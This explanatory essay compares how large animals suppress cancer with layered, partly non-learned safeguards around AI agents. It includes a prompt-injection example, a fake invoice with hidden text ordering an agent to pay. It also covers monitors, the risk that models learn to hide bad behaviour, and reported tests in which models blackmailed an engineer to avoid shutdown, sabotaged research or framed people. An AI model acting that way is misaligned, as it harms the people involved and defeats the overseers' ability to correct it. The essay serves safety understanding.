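# Cancer suppression in large animals as a model for layered AI safeguards

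## Cancer barriers, Peto's paradox and layered AI safety

Peto's paradox is the observation that cancer risk across species does not rise in proportion to number of cells and lifespan. *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a whale has about 1,000 times as many cells as a human, and a single rogue cell can start a cancer. If every cell carried the same small risk, whales should be full of tumours, but they do not seem to be. A common explanation is that large, long-lived animals evolved more barriers, which are mechanisms in a cell or body that must fail before a tumour can form.

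AI developers face a similar problem. A widely used AI system takes an enormous number of actions, and a single one may do serious harm. Its behaviour comes from training, so nobody can confirm by reading its code that it will never take a harmful action. One approach is to put several independent safeguards around the system, made of ordinary code or hardware with no trained components. It is unclear whether the whale is a good reason to do this, but it is an appealing one, because large animals keep trillions of unreliable cells in order for decades and engineers have few working examples on that scale.

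### How a cell becomes cancerous

Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA. A human cell has six billion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) to copy, and it inevitably makes some mistakes (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017, *Peto's Paradox*). A lasting change to the DNA is called a mutation. People also inherit some mutations from their parents, and environmental exposures such as tobacco smoke cause others, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* *Cancer risk across mammals* notes that most mutations are harmless.

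Dangerous mutations tend to fall on three types of gene. Proto-oncogenes drive normal growth, and a mutation can leave one stuck on. Tumour suppressor genes restrain division or remove damaged cells. DNA repair genes mend faults in the DNA. A hit is a mutation or other change that disables one barrier or switches on uncontrolled growth. Cells carry two copies of most genes, and one working copy of a tumour suppressor gene is usually enough, so it usually takes two hits to lose the gene's function.

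In the multistage model, cancer starts once a single cell has collected a set number of mutations. Retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of early childhood, needs only two, both in the gene *Rb*. *The real war on cancer* (Nunney, 2012) argues that it is probably the only human cancer with so few barriers, and that a single tumour suppressor gene is enough there because the embryonic retina is tiny and soon stops dividing. The classic estimate for cancers of the colon, stomach and pancreas, among others, is six or seven mutations.

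One hit can make the next more likely, though. If a cell's first hit lets it multiply, its many descendants all carry that hit, and any of them can acquire the next one. In Nunney's example, having a clump of 100 such cells instead of one makes every later mutation 100 times as likely.

### What the barriers do

DNA repair acts first. Enzymes find and mend broken or mismatched stretches of DNA, ideally before the cell copies them again. If damage remains, the cell can stop dividing, either until the repair is finished or permanently. If the damage is bad enough, the cell can kill itself in an orderly process called apoptosis. The protein p53, encoded by the tumour suppressor gene TP53, helps trigger both responses. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome are born with one defective copy of TP53 and have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%, according to Tollis and colleagues.

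Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, are another barrier. They get shorter each time a cell divides, until it can no longer divide. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild them, but most human cells keep it switched off, so a growing tumour has to turn it back on. The last barrier is outside the cell: the immune system, which destroys some abnormal cells. As evidence, Nunney cites the higher rates of certain cancers in people whose immune systems are suppressed.

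Cancer biologists sort many of the genes behind these barriers into "caretakers", which keep mutations from building up and include the repair genes, and "gatekeepers", which stop a cell from dividing when it shouldn't. The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because an animal could in principle get less cancer either by having fewer faults or by containing the faults it has.

Any single barrier to cancer is easy to overrate, because the same reasoning can make each one look like the whole answer. Frank (2016), in *The nature of cancer research*, a commentary on Peto's original article, gives the example of immunity. Every aggressive tumour has escaped the immune system, and a body whose immune system caught every tumour would have no disease. The same reasoning applies to each of the other steps that a cancer requires. Frank thinks this is one reason why cancer research has split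 into camps, each with its own favourite mechanism.

### What Peto noticed

In work with mice, the English epidemiologist Richard Peto had seen that the chance of a tumour depended on how long the animals were exposed to benzpyrene, a chemical that causes cancer. This work led him to compare mice with people in 1977. A man has 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least 30 times as long, yet the two seemed to have broadly similar chances of developing a carcinoma (a cancer of the tissues that line or cover organs). Peto asked whether human stem cells, the long-lived cells that renew a tissue, could really be a billion or a trillion times more "cancer proof" than a mouse's, and found the idea "biologically pretty implausible".

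The billion and the trillion are far larger than 1,000 times 30 because time counts for far more than size. The frequency of many cancers rises with about the sixth power of age. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, connects this with the five or six mutations that most adult cancers require. Thirty to the sixth power is about 730 million, and multiplying that by 1,000 for the extra cells gives 730 billion, close to Peto's trillion. With the fourth power instead, the result would be a little under a billion.

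Peto did not claim to know what accounted for the difference, but presumed that it had somehow evolved along with the ability to grow big and live to seventy. Leonard Nunney, who named the paradox in 1999, proposed that natural selection directly favors cancer suppression when a species gets larger, because more of its members would otherwise die of cancer before breeding. Any variant that suppressed the cancer would therefore spread.

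Caulin and colleagues later took an equation that roughly matches the incidence of bowel cancer in people and raised the number of cells a thousandfold to model a blue whale, keeping the mutation rate and the number of mutations needed for cancer the same. The equation gives humans a risk of about 2.5% by age 90. It predicts bowel cancer in more than half of blue whales by age 50 and in all of them by age 80, though some live past 100. *Resolving Peto's paradox* similarly calculates that a cancer affecting 1% of mice would affect every animal with the size and lifespan of a human if nothing else changed.

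Whales do get cancer. *Return to the Sea, Get Huge, Beat Cancer* reports that 27% of beluga whales found dead in Canada's St. Lawrence estuary had it. Cancer rates in wild whales are hard to estimate, and most of what biologists know about cancer across species comes from zoo animals. Researchers still disagree about whether large species have a somewhat higher risk than small ones or no higher risk, but in both cases the risk is well below what size alone would predict.

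### Taller people and larger dogs

Within a single species, larger individuals do get more cancer. Green, Cairns and colleagues (2011), in *Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study*, followed 1.3 million middle-aged women in the UK, who developed 97,376 cancers. Each extra 10 cm of height was associated with a 16% higher risk, after adjustment for smoking, socioeconomic status, weight and several other factors. The tallest group, averaging 174 cm, had 37% more cancer than the shortest, averaging 153 cm. In a Korean cohort of nearly 23 million adults, *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer* found a 28% higher risk in the tallest fifth than in the shortest.

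Cell number may not fully explain why taller people get more cancer. *A growing link* describes a rival explanation, in which growth factors such as IGF-1 both increase height and directly raise cancer risk. However, most of the genetic variants that link height with cancer are unrelated to IGF-1, so it cannot be the only cause. Nunney also calculated that the height effect is about as large as the difference in cell number would produce.

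Dogs span a much wider range of sizes, from a 2 kg Chihuahua to a 77 kg mastiff. Nunney (2024), in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*, cites US records in which cancer accounted for 4% of deaths in miniature pinschers and 55% in Bernese mountain dogs. Deaths from cancer rise with breed weight up to 30–40 kg and then level off. This plateau is compatible with the theory because large dogs die younger and so have less time to collect hits. A formula Nunney used for UK breeds gives a median age at death of about 12 years for a 5 kg dog and about 8 years for a 60 kg dog. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* describes cancer as the only cause of death studied so far whose rate increases with breed weight.

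People of different heights have much the same barriers against cancer. So do dogs of different breeds, because humans bred them for size too recently for selection to have caught up. Larger people and dogs therefore have more cells without more barriers, and they tend to get more cancer. Something about a whale's cells or body must differ from a mouse's to offset its far greater number of cells, and extra barriers are an obvious candidate.

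### Learned components and the layers around them

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training. Developers run it on large amounts of text and adjust billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. Nobody writes the rules it follows. A learned component is any part of an AI system whose behaviour comes from training. An AI agent is a system that lets a learned component act, for instance by sending emails or spending money.

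Some of the safeguards around an agent are learned components too. A trained classifier is a model that reads another model's inputs or outputs and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. Explicit rules, code, a mathematical proof or hardware, rather than training, determine what a non-learned safeguard does. Examples include a spending cap in a payment program and a computer with no internet connection.

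Engineers call a safeguard a layer when it is one of several, each meant to stop harms that the others let through. Defence in depth means using several layers so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes, but when a hazard gets through one slice, the next normally stops it. An accident happens when the holes line up.

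*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan of this kind from Google DeepMind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first line of defence against a model with bad aims is to train it well. The second assumes that training has failed and treats the model as a computer security team would treat an untrusted employee, with monitoring and limits on access. The plan combines learned and non-learned layers, and it particularly emphasises monitoring because AI monitors should improve as AI does. It therefore supports using layers but does not argue for keeping training out of them.

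A small example makes the parts easier to tell apart. Suppose a plumbing firm uses an AI agent to read its email and pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent's language model is the learned component, and the firm puts three layers around it:

- A trained classifier reads each incoming email and each payment that the agent proposes, and blocks those that look fraudulent.
- The payment program, which is ordinary code, refuses any payment above £1,000 and any payment to an account that is not on the firm's list of suppliers.
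- The agent can draw only on a separate bank account with no overdraft, which never holds more than £3,000. It has no password for the main account.

Suppose a fraudster emails a fake invoice for £900, with a line of hidden text that tells the agent to pay at once. The classifier misses it and the agent follows the instruction, but the payment program blocks the payment because the fraudster's account is not on the list. If a clerk had carelessly added that account the week before, the payment would go through and more fake invoices might follow, but the bank would stop paying once the £3,000 ran out. Of these three safeguards, only the classifier is learned. The payment program and the bank don't check the agent's emails, so if the agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, only the classifier could catch it, and only if the firm had it check outgoing mail too.

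### Three views of the comparison

No one seems to have published the full argument from Peto's paradox to AI safeguards. Biologists, reliability engineers and AI researchers have each defended parts of it or of the case against it, and accepting one part doesn't commit them to the rest. Together, these parts form three views.

One view is that large animals evolved more barriers to cancer because they have more cells that could become cancerous, and that engineers should likewise surround a learned component with several independent, non-learned safeguards. Another is that the better lesson is to prevent faults at their source, as animals do when their cells repair DNA well or divide less often. On this view, engineers should first work on making the learned component itself more reliable. A third view is that the comparison shouldn't be trusted at all, because mutations arise largely by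 chance, while AI failures can follow a pattern or be caused by someone looking for holes in the safeguards, and so may get through several layers at once.

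## The case for stacking independent barriers

If harm requires several unlikely, independent failures, its probability is the product of their probabilities. Adding one barrier can therefore offset a huge increase in the number of opportunities for harm. Leonard Nunney's model applies this reasoning to cancer in animals, and AI researchers have used much the same arithmetic to argue for layered safeguards.

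### A formula for cancer risk

Elephants descend from an animal that was probably about the size of a rock hyrax, a 3 kg African mammal that looks like a large guinea pig. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, estimated how much extra protection against cancer the lineage needed as it grew. He used a formula from the multistage model:

p = C(ukT)^M

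Here p is the chance that an animal develops a particular type of cancer, and the other letters are:

- C, the number of stem cells in the tissue
- u, the mutation rate, meaning the chance that a cell takes a particular hit in one division
- k, the number of times a stem cell divides each year
- T, the number of years
- M, the number of hits it takes to start the cancer

Nunney counts T only up to the age when the animals stop breeding and caring for their young, because natural selection has little effect on cancers that come later.

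Nunney's model can be illustrated with colorectal cancer in a hyrax. Scaling down from humans by body weight gives the animal about 10 million colorectal stem cells. Each divides 73 times a year, and hyraxes breed until about age 11. Nunney assumes a mutation rate (u) of 4 in a million per division and that cancer requires four mutations (M). Multiplying the mutation rate by the divisions per year (k) and the number of years (T) gives a 0.0032 chance that a given line of cells has acquired one particular mutation by age 11. The chance that it has acquired all four is 0.0032 to the fourth power, or roughly one in 9 billion. With 10 million lines of cells, the animal's overall risk is about 0.1%. Nunney chose the mutation rate to produce that risk, so the 0.1% is a starting point for the model rather than a finding.

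An elephant has about 13.4 billion of these stem cells and breeds until about 65. If four hits were still enough, the formula would give a p of about 1,700, which is impossible for a probability. The formula works only when p is small, because it adds up the risks of all the cells as though no two could turn cancerous in the same animal. *Resolving Peto's paradox* gives the full version, p = 1 − (1 − (1 − e^(−ukT))^M)^C, which is one minus the chance that no cell turns cancerous. This p can't go above 1, and for this elephant it is almost exactly 1. The 1,700 is roughly the number of colorectal tumours the elephant would start by age 65.

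Size and time contribute about equally to the elephant's higher predicted risk. The elephant has 1,300 times as many stem cells as the hyrax. It breeds until an age only six times as great, but the formula raises time to the fourth power, which gives a factor of about 1,200. Together, the two factors multiply the predicted risk by 1.6 million.

One way to bring the risk back down to 0.1% is to raise M. By age 65, an elephant's line of cells has a 1.9% chance of having taken any particular hit, so each extra hit that a cancer requires cuts the risk about 53-fold. Reaching 0.1% takes 3.6 extra hits, or roughly two more suppressor genes at two hits per gene. With only one more gene, nearly half of all elephants would still get the cancer, but two would bring the risk down to about 0.02%.

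The other way is to lower the mutation rate, u. Because the formula raises u to the fourth power as well, a 36-fold reduction would have the same effect as the 3.6 hits.

Nunney made the same estimates for liver cancer, and for manatees and humans, assuming that each species had a hyrax-like ancestor. The two columns for each cancer show alternative changes, either of which would keep the risk at 0.1%.

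| Species | Colorectal cancer: extra hits | Colorectal cancer: cut in mutation rate | Liver cancer: extra hits | Liver cancer: cut in mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 3.6 | 36-fold | 1.1 | 217-fold |
| Florida manatee | 2.3 | 13-fold | 0.7 | 46-fold |
| Human | 2.3 | 11-fold | 0.6 | 22-fold |

The gap between requiring one more hit and lowering the mutation rate is largest for liver cancer. Liver stem cells divide less than once a year, so each hit is very rare, and requiring one more greatly reduces the risk. But in Nunney's model liver cancer starts after only two hits, so the mutation rate is multiplied in only twice and has to fall much further to have the same effect.

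All of these figures may be too high, because the cells of large animals use energy more slowly and may also divide less often. If this effect is as large as Nunney thinks the data allow, the elephant's mutation rate would have to fall 12-fold for colorectal cancer and 74-fold for liver cancer. These reductions are much smaller, but the elephant would still need to evolve some extra protection.

### Why extra suppressor genes seem more likely

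In *Resolving Peto's paradox*, Nunney modelled the increase in body size from a mouse to a human and to a blue whale, and asked what would keep the lifetime risk of each of three cancers at 1%. If slower metabolism didn't help, the mutation rate would have to be more than 2,000 times lower in humans than in mice, and more than 120,000 times lower in whales than in mice. The measured mutation rates of mice and humans differ about threefold.

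A better immune system doesn't seem to explain how large animals suppress cancer either. If a mouse's immune system caught no cancer cells, a human's would have to catch all but seven in a billion to control colorectal cancer. Organ transplant patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, yet cancers with no known link to infection are only 1.7 times as common in them as in other people. If a healthy immune system caught nearly every cancer cell, the increase should be far larger. An immune system can also become only so aggressive before it attacks healthy tissue.

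The number of extra suppressor genes needed is much more modest. A human would need about two more than a mouse for liver cancer and six more for colorectal cancer, or between 1.5 and three if metabolism helps. Nunney also thinks evolution can add these genes fairly easily. Many suppressor genes are more active in some tissues than in others, so a single genetic change could activate an existing gene where the body needs it. A lower mutation rate probably depends on small changes to many genes, and selection may be too weak to spread them, though he calls this point speculative.

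The comparison is a little unfair to the other routes, because it considers whether each one could solve the whole problem alone. Nunney accepts that animals may have combined them, and his formula shows how well that can work. If the elephant's mutation rate were only three times lower, a single extra suppressor gene would bring its colorectal cancer risk to just under 0.1%. The formula therefore gives good reason to think that large animals needed more barriers, but less reason to think that barriers provided most of their protection against cancer.

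Extra genes help this much only if they act independently. With a second fully working TP53 gene, Nunney notes, a cell would need four hits instead of two to lose p53. A gene that only boosted the first TP53 would become useless once the cell lost the original, so he objects to treating the elephant's many shortened TP53 copies as extra barriers.

Some laboratory evidence fits the prediction that larger animals have more barriers. In 2004, Rangarajan and colleagues compared what it takes to make mouse and human fibroblasts (connective tissue cells) grow like cancer. Nunney reports that they had to disturb two molecular pathways in the mouse cells, those involving p53 and Raf. In the human cells, they had to disturb four more, those involving pRb, PP2A, telomerase and Ral-GEFs. Four extra pathways is about what the model predicts for a human, if each pathway counts as roughly one suppressor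 gene.

However, this evidence comes from one type of cell in two species, and mice and people differ in many ways besides size. The pattern also doesn't hold for every large animal, since bowhead whale fibroblasts needed fewer hits than human ones, according to the 2026 commentary *Insights into a long life without cancer*.

Nunney expects the number of barriers to vary within a body as well. Large tissues that divide quickly, such as the lining of the gut, should have more than small, slow ones. He considers about one to five suppressor genes plausible for any one cancer. Because evolution adds these genes in whole numbers, some tissues should have more protection than they need at a given time and others too little.

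### The same arithmetic for AI

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails one time in 100 with ten that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm occurs only when all of them fail, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. That is 100 million times lower than with the single technique, even though each of the ten fails ten times as often.

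As in Nunney's formula, a small chance is raised to the power of the number of barriers. The cancer version adds C, the number of opportunities. Suppose an AI agent takes a billion actions a year and one in 100,000 would do serious harm, for a total of 10,000 harmful actions a year. Five independent layers that each miss one in ten would together let through one harmful action every ten years. If people then used the agent a thousand times as much, three more layers of the same quality would keep that rate the same. Without them, the developer would have to make the agent itself a thousand times more reliable.

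The best reason to take the whale seriously as a model is that the number of barriers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of opportunities for failure. A modest number of mediocre barriers can therefore offset an enormous increase in those opportunities.

In one respect, the case for adding barriers is stronger in AI than in animals. Mutations break the barriers in a cell, so a lower mutation rate protects all of them at once, and a 36-fold cut in that rate can protect an elephant as much as requiring 3.6 extra hits. An AI agent's mistakes don't normally break the safeguards around it, so making the agent 36 times more reliable would cut harmful actions only 36-fold. Adding two independent layers that each miss one in ten harmful actions would cut them 100-fold.

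The preference for non-learned safeguards comes from the need for layers that fail independently. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails in similar circumstances. For example, suppose an existing layer misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second layer that misses only 5%, all of them among the cases the first misses, would still let 5% through. Adding an independent layer that misses 20% would let only 2% through.

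At the plumbing firm, one cleverly worded email might fool both the agent and the classifier, but no wording will make the payment program pay an account that isn't on its list.

### What the ten-layer sum assumes

Dung and Mai state two conditions. The first is that the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques that each fail one time in ten always failed together, the chance of harm would stay at one in ten. The second is that harm occurs only if every technique fails, so any one of them must be able to prevent it alone. Real safeguards often cover different harms, so an engineer has to count the layers separately for each kind of harm.

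The failure rates also have to be right. A few hundred trials can show that a layer fails about one time in ten, but nobody can run the tens of billions needed to check the combined rate directly. Confidence in a combined rate of one in ten billion therefore comes almost entirely from multiplying the rates of the individual layers, and a mistake about their independence could go unnoticed until something got through them all.

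Another assumption is that the layers can work together, and that adding one leaves the others as reliable as before. Dung and Mai point out that some alignment techniques (methods for giving a model the aims its developers intend) are easy to combine, but that others would require building the model very differently. Developers may therefore be unable to use every promising technique in the same system.

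Finally, we need to specify what the one-in-ten-billion chance applies to. If it is the chance that every layer misses a given harmful action, a trillion such actions would still produce about 100 disasters, much as a tiny cancer risk per cell adds up across a whale's many cells.

Cells and AI safeguards also differ in how their barriers fail over time. A line of cells can lose one barrier in youth and another decades later. A safeguard can also stay broken, as when the firm's clerk adds a fraudster's account to the list and nobody notices for a week. But the firm can check the list every morning and remove the account. An engineer can therefore measure T from the last inspection instead of using the age of the system, which is an advantage well-maintained layers have over an elephant's suppressor genes.

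Dung and Mai's calculation shows why several layers could be worth having, but their paper isn't a defence of non-learned safeguards. They examine seven alignment techniques, nearly all of which involve training, and worry that many share weaknesses. They leave out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly trained model, though they consider such methods promising additions because they differ so much from the seven techniques.

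### How far the advocates go

Baldi and Segerie, of the University of California, Irvine and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, make the broadest comparison between AI safety and protections found in nature. They observe that human intelligence is also dangerous and has produced wars, genocides and ever more destructive weapons. Evolution and society restrain it in layers: innate empathy, upbringing, moral principles, laws, the watchfulness of other people and, as a last resort, police and prisons. They match each layer with a counterpart in AI. Upbringing corresponds to training on human examples and feedback, moral principles to a short written constitution for the model, and prison to confining a dangerous system.

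The paper calls its first layer "genetic", but the term refers to an inborn aversion to harming others, not to genes that suppress tumours. Many of its AI layers also depend on training. The enforcement layer comes closest to non-learned safeguards because it includes off switches and tripwires that shut a system down when it goes outside set limits, but the paper also suggests AI police for this layer that could catch malicious AIs.

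Baldi and Segerie treat the comparison mainly as a source of ideas, and think any protection that people use against one another but not yet against AI is worth considering. They don't estimate how much safety each layer adds, and they admit that neither nature nor upbringing has made humans safe. They also note that an AI system, unlike a brain, can be copied exactly and quickly, and conclude that AI will need some safety methods with no human counterpart.

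In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues use the phrase "defense in depth" for measures against misuse, in which a person deliberately tries to do harm with an AI system. Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and may also try to remove the dangerous abilities. They add monitoring around the model and can restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users. Separately, they protect the model from theft, partly by limiting how many people can access the numbers that define it.

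Shah and colleagues also take some care to keep the plan's safeguards from failing together. They recommend that the people who attack the system to find its weaknesses work separately from those who build the defences, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, because the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The monitor would then be a much weaker barrier, even though nobody had changed it.

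Shah and colleagues want AI to help with oversight because it may come to exceed human abilities, and human overseers couldn't then manage alone. The plan's discussion of honest mistakes by an AI system is closer to the plumbing firm's payment program. The remedies it lists include "shields" that check whether an action is safe, but they consider severe harm from such mistakes less likely and leave the subject outside the plan.

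*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) draws lessons for AI from immune systems and computer security. An immune system has many types of cell and a huge variety of antibodies, so a germ that evades one may still encounter another. It combines inborn defences against common threats with others that adapt to new ones, and it restrains cells that would attack the body. Reis and La Cava want AI developers to combine methods in a similar way, in particular by studying both a model's behaviour and its internal activity, which researchers have mostly studied separately.

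Reis and La Cava base their comparison on defences against infection, not cancer. Nunney thinks the immune system does little to resolve Peto's paradox, so the two arguments draw on different parts of biology. Infection may be the better model for some AI risks, because germs evolve ways around the body's defences, much as attackers look for ways around a company's. Reis and La Cava accept that any such analogy has limits and offer only general lessons.

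The lesson closest to independent barriers is "strategic diversity", which means that developers should not check a model with the same methods they used to align it. One analogy is a cleaner who turns on a ceiling light and removes all the insects in view, while the rest run under the sofa. An inspector who relies on the same light will declare the room clean, but one with a torch will find the insects under the sofa.

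However, Reis and La Cava recommend integrating the methods closely, so that what one method finds can change how people interpret the results of another. That might help people spot a problem that neither method would reveal alone, but it could also let one error spread between methods. Many of their methods depend on training, and they expect the combination to need more computing power and produce more false alarms.

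## The case for preventing faults instead of adding barriers

A large animal could also avoid cancer by getting fewer mutations. In Nunney's formula, better DNA repair lowers the mutation rate and leaves the number of hits unchanged. The best evidence that a giant animal protects itself this way comes from the bowhead whale. This Arctic species can weigh more than 80,000 kg and live for more than 200 years, longer than any other mammal.

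### Fewer hits than a human cell

If large animals rely on extra barriers, a bowhead should have more of them than a person. In *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025) tested this by counting the changes needed to make a normal whale cell cancerous. They grew fibroblasts from whales that Iñupiat hunters had caught in Alaska and altered the cells in different combinations. They then suspended the cells in soft agar, a gel in which normal fibroblasts don't multiply because they need a surface to hold on to. They also injected two million cells at a time under the skin of mice with weak immune systems and watched for tumours for up to 60 days.

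Human fibroblasts needed five changes: the loss of p53, RB and PP2A, which all restrain growth, plus active telomerase and an overactive growth gene, *HRAS*. (Nunney counts six for human cells by splitting the effects of *HRAS* into two pathways.) Four changes were enough for whale cells, although the team had expected them to need more than five. The whale cells formed colonies in the gel and tumours in the mice even though their PP2A still worked.

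The team had first blocked p53 and RB with a viral protein, which might have had other effects on the cells. So they repeated the experiment by disabling the genes TP53 and RB1 directly, and the whale cells still became cancerous. These counts treat the loss of a gene as one change, although in a living animal it usually takes two, one to each copy of the gene.

Damaged whale cells weren't quicker to self-destruct than human cells. Their p53 was less active, and radiation killed no more of them. Elephants seem to be different, since researchers have linked their extra TP53 copies to damaged cells dying more readily. Whales do have the telomere barrier, but people have it too.

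### Fewer mutations and better repair

The whale's advantage was that its cells mutated less often. When Firsanov and colleagues sequenced tumours grown from whale, human and mouse cells, the whale tumours had the fewest new mutations, and large DNA rearrangements were especially rare in them. When the team exposed normal cells to a chemical that causes mutations, whale cells gained the fewest and mouse cells the most.

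Whale cells were about as good as human cells at nucleotide excision repair, which cuts out damage such as that caused by sunlight, but better at correcting mismatched DNA letters and mending double-strand breaks, in which both strands of the DNA snap. A cell can mend such a break by copying the sequence from an intact duplicate, or by joining the loose ends directly, which often deletes some letters. Whale cells did both more often than human, cow or mouse cells.

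Whale cells also made fewer errors when repairing DNA. The team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the same gene at the same place in human, cow, mouse and whale cells. Most of the human, cow and mouse copies ended up with deletions, while whale cells had the largest share of copies with the original sequence. CRISPR cut the gene about equally well in every species, so a lower cutting rate doesn't explain the whale result.

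Part of the explanation seems to be CIRBP, a protein that cells make more of in the cold. It was abundant in bowhead cells and largely undetectable in the other mammals tested, apart from humpback whales and dolphins. Human cells with added whale CIRBP repaired more DNA breaks and made fewer errors, while whale cells with less CIRBP repaired them less well. In human cells that already had all five changes, extra CIRBP delayed the growth of colonies and tumours. Both the whale and human versions of the protein helped fruit flies live longer and survive radiation, so the whale's advantage may come mainly from having so much of it.

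Some of that advantage may come from the bowhead's low body temperature. The team grew whale cells at 33 °C, close to that temperature, and the other species' cells at 37 °C. Human cells kept at 33 °C also made more CIRBP and became better at joining broken DNA ends.

Firsanov and colleagues acknowledge a larger caveat, which is that they tested fibroblasts, while most human cancers begin in epithelial cells, which line and cover organs. Those cells may need a different number of hits to become cancerous. The experiments also can't show how much of a living whale's protection comes from repair. Firsanov and colleagues conclude that extra tumour suppressors are not the only solution to Peto's paradox and that bowheads "may rely on" maintaining their DNA instead. They add that repair may suit a very long-lived animal because it preserves cells that stricter tumour suppression would kill.

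### How much a lower mutation rate helps

Mathematical models seem to give conflicting answers about whether better DNA repair could be enough to offset the added cancer risk of a large body. Caulin and colleagues calculated that a mutation rate 3.2 times lower would give a blue whale the same risk of bowel cancer as a human. In a second model, in which lines of stem cells can die out, a 2.3-fold reduction was enough. Nunney thinks the reductions needed are implausibly large, such as a drop of more than 2,000-fold from mouse to human.

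The two sets of figures come from essentially the same formula, C(ukT)^M, where M is the number of hits a cancer requires. The number of years, T, is inside the brackets with the mutation rate, u, so an animal that lives 40 times as long needs a mutation rate 40 times lower to keep the same risk, whatever the value of M. The number of cells, C, is outside the brackets, so as M rises, a smaller cut in the mutation rate is enough to offset extra cells. With six hits, a 3.2-fold lower rate cuts the risk about 1,000-fold (3.2^6), which offsets 1,000 times as many cells. With two hits, the same reduction cuts the risk only about tenfold.

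Caulin and colleagues compared humans with whales over the same 90 years and assumed that cancer takes six hits. In *Resolving Peto's paradox*, Nunney started from a mouse that lives two years and mostly assumed two or three hits. The table shows how far the mutation rate would have to fall in each comparison if cancer took two, three or six hits, leaving out any benefit from a slower metabolism.

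| Comparison | Increase in cells | Increase in lifespan | Two hits | Three hits | Six hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to blue whale (Caulin and colleagues) | 1,000-fold | None | 32-fold | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mouse to human (Nunney) | 3,000-fold | 40-fold | 2,200-fold | 580-fold | 150-fold |
| Mouse to blue whale (Nunney) | 7.5 million-fold | 45-fold | 123,000-fold | 8,800-fold | 630-fold |

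The required drop in mutation rate depends more on which species are compared than on the number of hits. Even with six hits, the rate would have to fall 150-fold between a mouse and a human, mainly because people live so much longer. Caulin and colleagues cite measurements showing that the human rate is 3.6 times lower than the mouse's, which they note is close to what their model requires. But that reduction accounts only for the difference in body size and leaves most of the difference in lifespan unexplained.

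Both results could be right. If a mouse's cancers take two or three hits and a human's bowel cancer takes six, the lineage that led to humans probably did add barriers. But once an animal has six barriers, a modest improvement in repair can protect a much larger body. Nunney's objection is therefore weaker for a whale, whose ancestors already had several barriers, than for a small animal with few.

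The bowhead needs stronger protection against cancer than Caulin's blue whale because it can live more than twice as long as the 90 years in the model. It is about 1,300 times as heavy as a person. If its bowel cells needed six hits to become cancerous, the same equation implies that its mutation rate would have to be about seven times lower than a human's. If they needed one hit fewer than a person's, as its fibroblasts seem to, the rate would have to be about 20 times lower.

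Slower cell division would reduce cancer risk in the same way as a lower mutation rate. In Caulin's main model, a whale would have roughly the same risk as a human if its bowel stem cells divided every 13 days instead of every four. None of these calculations allows for a cell multiplying into a clump after the first of the mutations needed for cancer, which could lead to cancer much sooner.

### Prevention and barriers multiply each other's effect

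In Caulin's main model, nearly every blue whale gets bowel cancer by age 90. Halving the whale's mutation rate would lower its risk to 33%. Requiring a seventh hit instead would lower it to 45%. Doing both would lower it to 0.5%, below the human risk of about 2.5%.

Lowering the mutation rate and requiring more hits each make the other more effective. At the human mutation rate, a line of bowel cells has about a 2.4% chance of taking any particular hit by age 90, so requiring one more hit cuts the cancer risk about 41-fold. Halving the rate halves that chance, and the extra hit then cuts the risk about 82-fold. Halving the rate also cuts the risk 64-fold when cancer takes six hits, and 128-fold when it takes seven. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor both, and a species with excellent repair could manage with fewer barriers.

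The case for preventing faults also applies to AI, but more weakly. An agent's ordinary mistakes don't damage its safeguard layers, so the benefits of training and of layers multiply. Training that makes harmful actions ten times rarer reduces harm as much as adding an independent layer that misses one in ten such actions.

But prevention can also reduce harms that the non-learned layers don't cover, such as the plumbing firm's agent sending a customer's address to a stranger.

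### Training a model to misbehave less

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described an attempt at this kind of prevention in unusual detail. Its researchers had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and can blackmail him to stop the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused this behavior and tried to remove the cause.

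They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and included no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

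The team then trained copies of Sonnet 4 in different ways and gave each one three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across the tests.

The most obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. The team got the same improvement from a set one twenty-eighth the size, made up of conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, even though this set looked much less like the tests.

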